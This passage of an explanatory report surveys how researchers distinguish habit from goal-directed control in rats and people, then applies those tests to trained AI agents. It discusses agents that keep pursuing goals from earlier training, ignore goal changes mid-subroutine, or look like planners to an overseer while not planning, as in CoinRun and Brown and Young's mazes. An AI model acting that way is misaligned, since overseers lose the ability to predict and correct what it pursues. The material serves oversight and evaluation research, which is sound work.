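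Having a choice can also preserve goal-directed control. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on two levers that produced different foods, both on interval schedules. Devaluing one food reduced pressing on the lever that produced it, even when that was the only lever present in the test. Devaluation did not reduce pressing in rats that had trained with a single lever and received the other food free.

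A conspicuous cue seems to have the opposite effect. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever entered the cage. Rats were still sensitive to devaluation after one session but lost that sensitivity rapidly, without long overtraining.

### Reading a partial drop

Devaluation often reduces an action without stopping it. In the 1983 experiment, the ratio-trained rats pressed less after devaluation, but about as much as the interval-trained rats, which devaluation had not affected. Perez and Dickinson infer that the two kinds of control add together:

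response strength = I × g + h

Here g is the strength of goal-directed control, h is the strength of the habit, and I is 1 while the subject wants the outcome and 0 once it has become worthless. Devaluation therefore reduces the sum gI + h to h. In the full model, an S-shaped curve turns this sum into a probability of responding.

Suppose goal-directed strength g is 0.4, habit strength h is 0.2, and responding is proportional to their sum. Devaluation removes the goal-directed part, leaving a third of the original responding. If devaluation leaves two thirds after more training, h may have grown to 0.8 while g stayed at 0.4, since 0.8 is two thirds of 1.2. Or h may have stayed at 0.2 while g shrank to 0.1, since 0.2 is two thirds of 0.3. An experimenter who looks only at the share of responding that survives cannot tell which change occurred. In Perez and Dickinson's simulations, both happen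 during long training.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as desirable as before but stops the action from making it more likely. A simple measure of the link is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a press brings food 10% of the time and waiting never does, ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter now delivers food just as often when the animal waits, ΔP falls to 0, and the animal no longer has any reason to press.

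*Inhibiting Rho kinase promotes goal-directed decision making and blocks habitual responding* describes a version of the test with a built-in comparison. Mice first learned to make two responses for food, and made both equally often. The experimenters then made one response less likely to earn a reward and delivered its pellets without requiring the response, while the other response still worked as before. In a final test without food, a mouse that had noticed the change favoured the response that still worked, whereas a mouse acting from habit made both.

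This procedure tests whether the animal uses its knowledge of what the action does, while devaluation also tests whether it considers what the outcome is worth. Smith and Graybiel describe habits as insensitive to changes in either. But the animal has to experience the new arrangement, and a model-free learner can also adjust through experience, so failure to adjust is better evidence of habit than successful adjustment is of planning.

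A related test uses a maze and changes neither the food nor its location. Smith and Graybiel describe a cross-shaped maze in which a rat starts from the south arm and turns right to find food in the east. The experimenter then starts it from the north. A rat that has learned where the food is turns left, but an overtrained rat may turn right again and end up in the west arm.

### What survives beneath a habit

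Disrupting different parts of a rodent's brain can push its behaviour towards habit or away from it. The clearest evidence concerns the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Gillan and Robbins, 2014) reviews experiments in which damage to its inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, produced habitual responding. When its outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, was disrupted, animals remained sensitive to the outcome's value even after extended training.

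Two neighbouring areas of the prefrontal cortex seem to divide the roles in a similar way. *Rho kinase* reports that inactivating the prelimbic cortex made mice worse at choosing actions by their consequences. Disrupting the infralimbic cortex can make normally habitual behaviour sensitive to outcomes again. Gillan and Robbins consider the prefrontal evidence less settled, partly because nobody is sure which areas of the human brain correspond to these two.

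An animal with permanent damage may never have formed the habit, so lesions alone reveal little about what knowledge remains once a habit has formed. Temporary silencing is more informative. Smith and Graybiel's review includes studies that briefly suppressed the infralimbic cortex with drugs, or with light in genetically modified cells. Suppose an overtrained rat ignores devaluation when this region is working but responds to it when the region is silenced. The test delivers no food, so the rat can't be learning the connection between lever and food during the test. It must have kept that knowledge throughout, and the habit must have prevented the knowledge from affecting the action.

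In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* (2018), Barker, Glen and colleagues suppressed the infralimbic cortex in mice only at the moment of each press. Habitual mice became sensitive again to a change in what the action produced. This was a contingency test, so new learning is harder to rule out than it would be with devaluation. They also found that activity in the region reflected the results of actions while behaviour was goal-directed, but not once it was habitual. If the mice still knew what their actions produced, that knowledge was probably stored somewhere else.

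Researchers disagree about what the infralimbic cortex contributes. It might store the link between cue and response, but Gillan and Robbins also discuss the proposal that it arbitrates, by inhibiting goal-directed control in favour of actions that have worked before. Barker, Torregrossa and Taylor (2013), in *Bidirectional modulation of infralimbic dopamine D1 and D2 receptor activity*, note that both inactivating it and infusing it with the chemical messenger dopamine can restore flexible behaviour, so its role cannot be simply on or off. Disrupting the dorsolateral striatum, its dopamine supply or its connection with part of the amygdala can also restore flexible behaviour, which suggests that many regions support a habit together.

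A habit may also persist after it disappears from behaviour. Smith and Graybiel describe recordings from the dorsolateral striatum of rodents as they practised running a maze. With training, cells there became most active at the beginning and end of each run. This pattern faded when the experimenters removed the rewards, but returned almost fully formed when they restored them.

The silencing experiments mean that when a learner keeps acting the same way, an overseer has only weak evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge. The household agent that Guo and colleagues studied may have been similar, since its network contained information about consequences that the agent mostly did not use.

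### The search for overtraining effects in people

For years, only one experiment, published by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had produced habits in people through long practice. Participants learned to press keys for two snacks, each paired with a different abstract image. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one snack until they no longer found it appealing. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it. Brain scans also showed increasing activity during training in part of the putamen, which corresponds to the rodent's dorsolateral striatum.

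de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce the same effect, carried out between 2011 and 2016. In one, a square on the left or right of a screen warned participants of an electric shock to that wrist, which they could prevent by pressing a pedal. One group practised twice with each signal and another group 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told participants they had done so, and watched whether they still pressed that pedal. A second experiment used a loud noise in place of shocks, and a third rewarded correct responses. The last two repeated Tricomi's task. Longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of them.

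Small samples are unlikely to explain the failures. The effect that Tricomi and colleagues reported was so large that a study of 16 people would detect it in most attempts. De Wit and colleagues used at least 24 people in each group, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect roughly half that size. A fairer objection is that 33 trials with each signal, all in one session, hardly counts as overtraining, but this doesn't apply to the two direct repetitions of Tricomi's task.

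Two later projects also failed to find the effect. Pool and colleagues ran Tricomi's task at several sites, and Gera and colleagues ran it with participants in a brain scanner, as in the original. In both, people reduced their pressing for the devalued snack about as much after long training as after short training.

When the researchers sorted participants by how much they had adjusted, however, most people in both studies fell into a group that had barely changed its behaviour. Pool and colleagues proposed that many people had formed habits after just one day of the task, leaving little room for further practice to have an effect. Gera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. If they are right, the task is a quick and useful way to study habits. But these participants may simply have still wanted the snack.

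### Participants who still want the outcome

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why a person who has just eaten a lot of crisps might go on earning more. They don't have to eat the crisps straight away, so they may be saving them for later. They may think a high score will please the experimenter, or keep going because the alternative is to sit and do nothing. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or to get the experiment over with. The test would label all of these people habitual, even though they would be acting for a reason.

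To remove these reasons, the researchers replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 participants pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount. One group completed two blocks of training in a day, and the other completed twelve over three days. A message then announced a crisis, after which each gold bar would reduce the participant's earnings. Participants saw no rewards during the test that followed.

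They measured how far each person adjusted with

adaptation = (valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

where each term is a rate of pressing. Someone who pressed three times a second for both pictures, and then dropped to one for gold while continuing at three for diamonds, would score 0 − (−2) = 2. A person acting purely from habit would score about 0.

Longer training again failed to produce more habitual behaviour. But this time 71 of the 107 participants clearly adjusted, and even the remaining 36 mostly scored above zero. The share who clearly adjusted was 56% after short training and 77% after long training. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one day of practice had already made habits as strong as the task could make them.

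People who adjusted less tended to be those for whom devaluation had worked less well. Participants rated how pleasant they found each picture after the announcement, and those whose ratings differed less also tended to adjust less (a rank correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the earlier snack data and found the same relationship, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The drop in people's hunger did not predict how much they adjusted. The average rating of the devalued snack had fallen in both earlier studies, so checking the group as a whole had hidden the people for whom devaluation failed.

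These correlations are modest and, when squared, account for only about 4% to 10% of the variation in ranks, although brief ratings are a crude measure and would understate a stronger relationship. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and they had expected to find one group of participants instead of two. Their procedure also did more than make an outcome worthless, because gold now cost participants money. People have more reason to suppress a habit that loses them money than one that earns a snack they don't want, so some participants may have had habits that the test did not reveal. The study is good evidence that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look habitual, but not that nobody in the earlier studies had a habit.

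Experiments with cues support the same concern. In *Motivational control of habits*, Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) taught 41 people which symbols went with which fictional currencies and, separately, which buttons earned each currency. Seeing a symbol then made people press the matching button more, although they had never practised pressing it with the symbol present. Some researchers attribute this effect to a habit system because it has persisted after overeating made a food reward less valuable. But when Eder and colleagues declared one currency worthless, its symbol lost its effect.

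They also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers made lemonade taste bad. The cue for lemonade lost its influence if participants had to drink the lemonade immediately after the test, but not if they would drink it later. Apparent insensitivity to an outcome's value can therefore depend on how soon the person will experience the outcome.

### Removing the time to override a habit

People may form habits in these experiments but suppress them when they have time to think. Hardwick and colleagues tested this with a forced-response procedure, in which participants must respond at a fixed moment and the experimenter varies how long before that moment the signal appears. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* summarises the results. One group practised matching four signals to four keys for 4,000 trials over four days, while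 another practised only until they learned the matches, which took about 40 trials on average. The experimenters then swapped the keys assigned to two of the signals.

The group with more practice pressed the old key more often when participants had little time to respond, but the groups did not differ when they had more than 600 milliseconds. Practice had strengthened the old response, but an ordinary test without time pressure would not have shown this.

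Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* whether time pressure would have the same effect on a devaluation test. Two groups, of 29 and 28 people, trained for six days on the same task, 1,440 trials each. Participants helped a character called Sam contact four organisations by phone or bicycle, and each organisation let Sam meet people or spend time in nature. In the final test, participants had to respond in time with a tone and had 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare.

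One group now had to contact two of the organisations the other way. When participants had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they often gave the old response. With 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, they did so about 19 percentage points less often, and with more than 1.1 seconds, about 28 points less often. This agrees with what Hardwick and colleagues found.

The other group learned that Sam was bored with one of the two outcomes, so they should stop responding to the organisations that provided it. Even with the least time, they held back on about 83% of these trials. They responded to the devalued outcome slightly more often when they had more time, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Much of this increase came from two people who appeared to be doing the reverse of what they were told.

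Holding back is ambiguous under time pressure, because people also do it when they are not ready. In the shortest period, participants failed to respond on about 21% of the trials where they should have. Rafei and colleagues therefore calculated

habit index = 1 − [P(press | valued) − P(press | devalued)]

A person who presses on 80% of valued trials and 20% of devalued ones scores 0.4 on the index. In the devaluation group, which had to withhold a practised response, the average index began at 0.38 and fell by only about 0.06 when people had more time to respond. In the other group, which had to replace the response with another, a comparable index began at 0.50 and fell by about 0.41. Time pressure therefore exposed the practised response well in the second group but barely in the first. Because everyone trained for six days, the study cannot show how much of either effect came from practice.

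Another problem was that participants became worse at identifying which outcome each organisation provided, falling from 93% correct in the first session to 79% in the last. Those who remembered less tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued outcomes, although this relationship was clear only after the researchers excluded the two people who had not followed the instructions. People can lose some of their knowledge of the outcomes during practice, whereas rats may keep theirs even after forming a habit. Rafei and colleagues retaught the outcomes before the test for this reason.

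Habits may also affect withholding only after much longer practice. Rafei and colleagues cite a study by Du and Haith, which found that overtraining affected withholding only with associations that participants had already learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

### Weak planning or strong habit

Gillan and colleagues compared how people learned with how they behaved in a devaluation test. Ninety participants made choices for gold and silver coins in a version of the two-step task, which distinguishes model-based from model-free learning, and each choice cost them one cent. After one colour of coin became worthless, participants who had relied more on model-based learning were better at not responding for it. How much they had relied on model-free learning made no detectable difference.

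The result suggests that failure on the test mainly reflects weak planning. If cached values were the main reason people failed, those who used them most should have failed most. The result does not rule out habits that grow through repetition, because the two-step task does not measure those.

de Wit and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about people with compulsive disorders, who often continue responding after devaluation. If long practice does not make healthy people fail these tests, a patient's failure is more likely to come from impaired goal-directed control than from unusually strong habits. An overseer who finds that an agent ignores a devalued outcome faces the same uncertainty, which Schulz and Scheuber's proposed comparison of briefly and extensively trained copies would help to resolve.

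### Where the test goes wrong

A false positive labels an action a habit when something else explains it, and a false negative misses a habit that is there.

| Error | Cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The subject still wants the outcome | Check each individual's desire for it, not just the group average |
| False positive | The subject has another reason to act, such as boredom or pleasing the experimenter | Make each response cost something |
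| False positive | The subject has forgotten which action produces which outcome | Test this knowledge just before devaluation, and reteach it if necessary |
| False positive | Planning is weak, but the habit is no stronger than usual | Compare subjects with short and long training |
| False negative | The subject has time to override the habit | Limit preparation time and require a different response instead of none |
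| False negative | The outcome now carries a penalty, which gives the subject a strong reason to override the habit | Make the outcome worthless without making it harmful |
| False negative | The subject experiences the devalued outcome during the test and learns to stop | Test in extinction |
| False negative | The devaluation procedure suppresses all responding | Compare with an action whose outcome is still valuable |

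## Finding out whether a trained network plans

Someone who oversees an artificial network has two advantages over an experimenter with a rat. They can look up how developers trained the network, and they can read and alter its internal activity. The first advantage is limited, because the training algorithm only determines how the weights change during training. A network trained with a model-free algorithm may still choose its actions by something other than model-free control, including something that looks like planning, if that earned more reward.

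### A reward that follows a rare transition

The standard two-step task is the best-known behavioural test for planning, even though planning brings almost no extra reward in it. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the original version, in which action A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the other 30%, while action B does the reverse. The chances of reward after the second choice drift between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning.

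Suppose a learner values everything at 0.5 and moves an estimate one fifth of the way towards each new result. It chooses A, lands in b by the rare route, and receives a reward of 1. A model-free learner credits the action it took, so the value of A rises to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, and it tends to choose A again. A model-based learner credits the place where it found the reward. It raises the value of b to 0.6 and then works out

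Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It therefore tends to switch to B, which leads to b more reliably. The same arithmetic gives its tendencies after the other three possible results.

| Result of choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches to B | Switches to B |
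| Rare transition, reward | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches to B | Repeats A |

The two learners behave differently only after rare transitions. Researchers therefore measure how often a subject repeats its first choice after each kind of trial, and check whether the effect of a reward depends on the transition before it.

### A model-free algorithm that produced model-based behaviour

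In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave a version of this task to a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next. They chose a version in which planning earns more reward. Common transitions occurred 75% of the time. One second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the researchers picked the better state at random for each episode of ten trials. At every step, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs.

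The researchers trained the weights with a model-free algorithm, froze them, and tested the network on new episodes. Its choices matched the model-based column of the table. When the researchers withheld the reward input, the network performed no better than chance.

Since the weights did not change during the test, the network must have adapted through its internal activity. An agent with fixed weights can therefore learn within an episode if its training has given it a way to do so. It may also learn at a different speed from the algorithm that trained it. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the chances of reward changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, and the network relied more on recent rewards in the fast-changing ones.

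Wang and colleagues do not conclude that their network planned. They suspect that it used model-free control with a richer description of its situation.

### Fixed responses that look like plans

Akam and colleagues had shown how this could happen. They simulated several agents on a simplified task with 80% common transitions, a single action in each second-stage state, and reward chances of 80% and 20% that swapped from time to time. One agent treated the result of the previous trial as a cue. It learned four responses by ordinary model-free learning:

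- after a reward in a, choose A
- after a reward in b, choose B
- after no reward in a, choose B
- after no reward in b, choose A

If this agent chooses A, lands in b and gets a reward, it chooses B next, as a planner would, but without predicting where B leads. Akam and colleagues describe its strategy as essentially a fixed stimulus-response habit, so an agent can pass the standard test for planning by habit alone.

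A longer record of behaviour exposes this agent. Only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choice also reflects earlier trials, with an influence that fades gradually. But a second simulated agent had a fading memory too. It kept a running estimate of which state was currently better and had one fixed response for each possibility. In Wang and colleagues' version of the task, a single reward in b at the start of an episode would raise the probability that b is the better state from 0.5 to

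(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

An agent that has learned to choose B whenever b is probably better needs no further calculation. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, such an agent earned about as much as a planner and behaved very similarly. The researchers could tell the two apart only by fitting a detailed model of each to the choices. Wang and colleagues' network may well have learned a similar rule, because the transitions stayed the same throughout its training and it never had to work them out afresh.

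Even a model-free learner can produce part of the pattern. On the simplified task, a learner that ignored transitions still seemed to take them into account. When it already strongly preferred the better action, it usually chose that action, which made a common transition followed by a reward more likely. It then repeated the action, largely because of that earlier preference. Akam and colleagues removed this false signal by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one.

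Changing the transitions is a stronger safeguard. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues trained 17 mice to poke a top or bottom port. Each usually led to a particular side port, left or right, where the mice might get water. Every so often the researchers reversed which port led where. A fixed rule such as "after water on the left, choose the top" is wrong while the reversal lasts. The mice adapted to these reversals slightly faster than to changes in the chance of water, and a mixture of model-based and model-free control fitted their choices best.

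The reversals also changed what a planner should do. When transitions can change, each transition is evidence about where an action now leads, so a planner becomes more likely to repeat an action after a common transition, whatever the reward. An overseer who modifies the two-step task therefore has to simulate both kinds of learner on the new version before interpreting an agent's choices. A change that never occurred in training also makes a better test, because a network trained on thousands of reversals could in principle learn a separate set of responses for each arrangement.

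### Remembering where actions lead

A learner can also store where its actions usually lead without storing the individual steps. This is the successor representation. In the notation of Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to state s′ that the learner expects when it starts from s, with distant visits counting for less. It keeps the reward R(s′) of each state separately and combines the two when it has to choose:

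V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where the sum runs over all the states s′. If a reward changes, V changes at once. The learner would therefore pass an outcome devaluation test, and Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, point out that it looks goal-directed in the two-step task as well. But it stores M as a long-run total, which it updates only by travelling from s. If a path changes further along, M(s, s′) remains out of date.

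Carvalho and colleagues review an experiment designed to reveal this weakness. People learned two routes, one from state 1 through 3 to 5, which paid $10, and one from state 2 through 4 to 6, which paid $1. In further training, they always started at state 3 or 4. For some people, the payments at 5 and 6 had been swapped, while for others the payments were unchanged but 3 now led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Everyone then chose between states 1 and 2, and in both conditions the correct choice had become state 2.

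A model-free learner still chooses state 1, because it has not visited state 1 or 2 since the change and so their cached values are the same as before. A planner follows each route step by step and chooses state 2. A learner that uses the successor representation still expects state 1 to lead to state 5, so whether it chooses correctly depends on what changed. If state 5 now pays $1, the learner values state 1 at $1 (ignoring the discount for delay) and correctly switches to state 2. If state 5 still pays $10 but state 1 no longer leads there, the learner values state 1 at $10 and wrongly chooses it.

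It also has trouble when a place it rarely visits becomes valuable. Suppose a delivery robot usually turns left to a shop, where it earns 15. The few times it turned right, it went on to the warehouse only 2% of the time and otherwise ended up somewhere worth nothing. If a delivery to the warehouse now earns 45, the robot values turning right at 0.02 × 45 = 0.9 and keeps going to the shop. A planner would see that it could turn right and then continue to the warehouse every time.

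| Change after training | Model-free learner | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar destinations swap rewards | Keeps the old choice | Switches | Switches |
| The paths to them swap | Keeps the old choice | Keeps the old choice | Switches |
| A rarely visited place becomes the most rewarding | Keeps the old choice | Keeps the old choice | Switches |

People in the experiment partly adapted to both changes, but did better when the rewards had swapped than when the paths had. One explanation is that people plan but learn about rewards faster than about paths. A follow-up experiment tested this by changing only the reward at a place people had learned to avoid. They did about as badly as when the paths changed, which suggests that they partly relied on a successor representation.

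Musial and colleagues ran a larger version with 520 people, four routes and all of these changes. Standard forms of planning and model-free control could not explain the results, either alone or mixed. Some form of successor representation seemed likely, although planning that learns faster about rewards remained possible. In their simulations, the successor representation produced its characteristic pattern only when the agent gave little weight to distant rewards. When distant rewards mattered more, it failed after every type of change, so anyone using the test could mistake it for model-free control.

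To run this test on a trained network, an overseer would show the agent only the changed part of the environment, then start it from the beginning without feedback. If the agent's weights are fixed, it can get the new information only through its inputs or memory. Success after a change of path is good evidence that the agent combined the new fact with what it already knew, but it may have combined them before the test began. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes learners that update their stored expectations by replaying past experience between decisions, which makes them better at adapting to such changes.

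An agent that relies on a successor representation could easily mislead an overseer into thinking it plans if the overseer tests it only by changing its goal. The agent would respond well if the new goal was a familiar destination, but might fail if a usual route had closed or the goal was somewhere it seldom went.

### Reading a plan from a network's activity

Behavioural tests can rule out particular alternatives to planning, but there may always be another that nobody has thought of. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network instead. They say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

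The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network with three layers that performed three rounds of internal computation before each move. It learned to play over 250 million moves, using a model-free algorithm and no explicit model of the game.

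The researchers first trained two probes on the network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could also predict "never". The probes were deliberately simple, using only the 32 numbers that one layer held for each square, so they had little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves. They did far better than similar probes that received the picture of the board, which means that the network's activity already encoded much of what the agent was going to do.

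When the researchers drew these predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one that would. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluated its plans, but this evidence is weaker than the rest because the examples were selected.

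To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the agent's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of a similar size instead.

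| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route: probe's pattern | Random pattern | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often worked too, at rates that varied greatly between sets, so disturbing the network was sometimes enough to make it abandon the short route. The result is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random patterns almost never worked. The researchers specified only the start of the long route, and the agent found the rest by itself. In the examples they show, the arrows also changed to form a new path.

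The researchers found further evidence by giving the agent extra time to think. They made it stand still for five moves at the start of a level, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. With each round, the plan they read from its activity predicted its later actions more accurately. Among versions of the network saved early in training, those whose plans were easier to read solved more additional puzzles, out of 1,000, when given the extra time. This last result is only a correlation, but together with the interventions it is strong evidence that this agent planned. It is still unknown whether other networks learn to plan in environments less like puzzles.

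### What would count as evidence of habit

Evidence that a network can plan does not show that it plans every action. Bush and colleagues did not look for habits, and their agent practised on many different levels, which is a poor way to form a habit. The same methods could test for a habit if the agent practised one level far more than the others. An overseer could then move a target in that level and see whether the agent still pushed the box to the old position.

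If it did, the plan inside the network would help to explain why:

- **The plan leads to the new target, but the agent makes the old push.** This is the strongest evidence of habit, because the agent has worked out what to do and does something else. Altering the plan should then have little effect on the push.
- **The plan leads to the old position.** The agent is probably still planning, but for the wrong goal or with an outdated picture of the board.
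- **The probes find no plan.** This is weak evidence by itself. The network may hold a plan in a form that a simple probe cannot read, or it may be unable to solve the changed level.

In the last case, the overseer should check whether the agent can plan a similar route in a less familiar level. In every case, the overseer should look for positive evidence that the familiar layout triggers the push. That evidence could come from the two checks that Schulz and Scheuber proposed, which are silencing the response to the cue and comparing copies of the agent with more and less practice.

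The effect of extra thinking time is harder to interpret. If the agent makes the old push no matter how long it waits, planning is not controlling that action. If it makes the old push when it has to move immediately but corrects itself after a pause, it may have a habit that planning can override. People also overrode their habits when they had more time to respond.

### Goals left over from earlier training

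An agent can also plan well but pursue the wrong thing. The CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin, had only one stage of training. Many current AI systems go through several stages with different objectives, so an overseer also needs to know what happens to a goal from an earlier stage.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had a second stage of training with a different goal. Each stage lasted three million steps, with a new maze in every episode. The researchers then tested 276 pairs of objects, putting each pair in 100 mazes and recording which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been part of a goal.

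The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that a larger gap between two scores meant a stronger preference. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

Values from the first stage persisted after the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had a much stronger preference for blue objects and diamonds than an agent trained only on the red cross. Across all two-stage agents, a colour or shape that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than it did in similar agents that had never trained on it.

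Brown and Young's explanation is that training raises the value of the current goal's features only until the agent pursues that goal reliably. In a simplified version of their model, every feature is equally noticeable and an object needs a total value of 4 for the agent to pursue it reliably. Training on a blue diamond gives 2 to blue and 2 to diamond. Training on a red cross then gives 2 to red and 2 to cross, and leaves blue and diamond unchanged because the second-stage mazes contain neither.

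The result is different if the two goals share a feature. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. A red cross is then already worth 2, so the second stage adds only 1 each to red and cross. Red ends at 3 and cross at 1, which is half the value cross would have gained from training on the red cross alone. The real agents showed the same pattern, with a stronger preference for the shared feature and a weaker one for the new feature.

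The full model, which allows some features to be more noticeable than others, predicted the preferred object correctly in 88% of cases. A version that considered both stages of training but ignored their order was correct in 87%, and one that considered only the last stage was correct in 77%. To predict what such an agent will pursue, an overseer therefore needs to know all the goals it has trained on, but their order seems to matter much less. These results come from one type of network in simple mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

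The experiment doesn't establish that these persistent values are habits. The agents' choice of destination persisted, but they had to find their way through a new maze each time. In the sequences that revealed the effect, the first object was also absent from the second stage, so the agents never had a chance to learn that it no longer earned a reward. A goal-directed agent would have kept its old preference too. Brown and Young also didn't compare short and long practice on the first goal, so there is no evidence that repetition caused the persistence.

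The agents may not have been goal-directed either, since a simple tendency to steer towards anything blue could produce the same preferences. To find out, an experimenter would have to make blue objects worthless and see whether the agent still went to them. These agents see only a picture of the maze, so there is no obvious way to tell them about the change without retraining. The experimenter could run the test on an agent that also received a written goal or, like Wang and colleagues' network, a record of its recent rewards.

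Whether an agent is acting from habit or pursuing a leftover goal would affect where the overseer looks for trouble. A habit should appear mainly in situations the agent has practised, but a leftover goal can also affect its behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

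## Checking learned subroutines that run without consulting the goal

An agent can choose its next action sensibly and still ignore a new goal until that action is finished, if it acts through learned subroutines that have no access to the goal. An overseer who changes the goal only when the agent is choosing will see it respond every time, and may wrongly conclude that it would also respond in the middle of a subroutine. To test the agent properly, the overseer needs to know where its subroutines begin and end, what training rewarded them for, and whether anything can interrupt them.

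### Options and the policy that chooses them

Reinforcement-learning researchers often describe subroutines as options, a term that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three parts:

o = ⟨I, π, β⟩

The initiation set, I, contains the situations in which the agent may start the option. The internal policy, π, chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition, β(s), is the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in situation s. For a robot that docks with its battery charger, Sutton and colleagues suggest an option that can start only when the charger is in sight and stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of it. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step.

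An option is more flexible than a recorded series of movements because its policy reacts to the situation. The docking robot, for example, can correct its course if it drifts. But the option reacts only to what its designers included in its input. If they left out the current instruction, a new instruction can't change what the option does or when it stops.

A top-level policy, μ, chooses an option, waits for it to stop, and then chooses again. The value of starting option o in situation s is

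Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k V(s′)]

where E means the average over everything that might happen, k is the number of steps the option takes, r₁ to r_k are the rewards on the way, and s′ is the situation in which it stops. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. V(s′) is the value of choosing again from s′, which is the average value of the options that μ might choose there:

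V(s) = Σ μ(s, o) Q(s, o)

Suppose a robot needs four steps to cross a room, each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the far doorway gives a reward of 20. With γ = 0.9, the option of crossing is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73 + 0.656 × 20, or about 9.7. If a new goal reduces the doorway's reward to 0, the option's value falls to about −3.4, and a top-level policy that recalculates won't start it. But if the robot is already halfway across when the goal changes, the top-level policy doesn't choose again until the robot reaches the doorway.

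Designers accept this because planning with options takes much less computation. Sutton and colleagues simulated a grid of four rooms joined by hallways and gave the agent options for walking to the exits of each room. When the agent planned in single steps, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one square in each round of calculation. With the options, they spread one room at a time, and the agent knew the best choice everywhere after two rounds. The goal was in a hallway where some of the options ended, which made planning easier. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning took more rounds and the agent needed single steps as well.

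A fixed set of options can also rule out the best behaviour. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the example of a skill for opening doors. The skill saves an agent from relearning the movements for each task, but it may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle.

### Subroutines with a reward of their own

Training can reward an option for its contribution to the whole task or for reaching a subgoal. The difference lies in what the agent counts when the option stops:

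Overall reward: E[r₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k V(s′)]

Subgoal reward: E[r₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k g(s′)]

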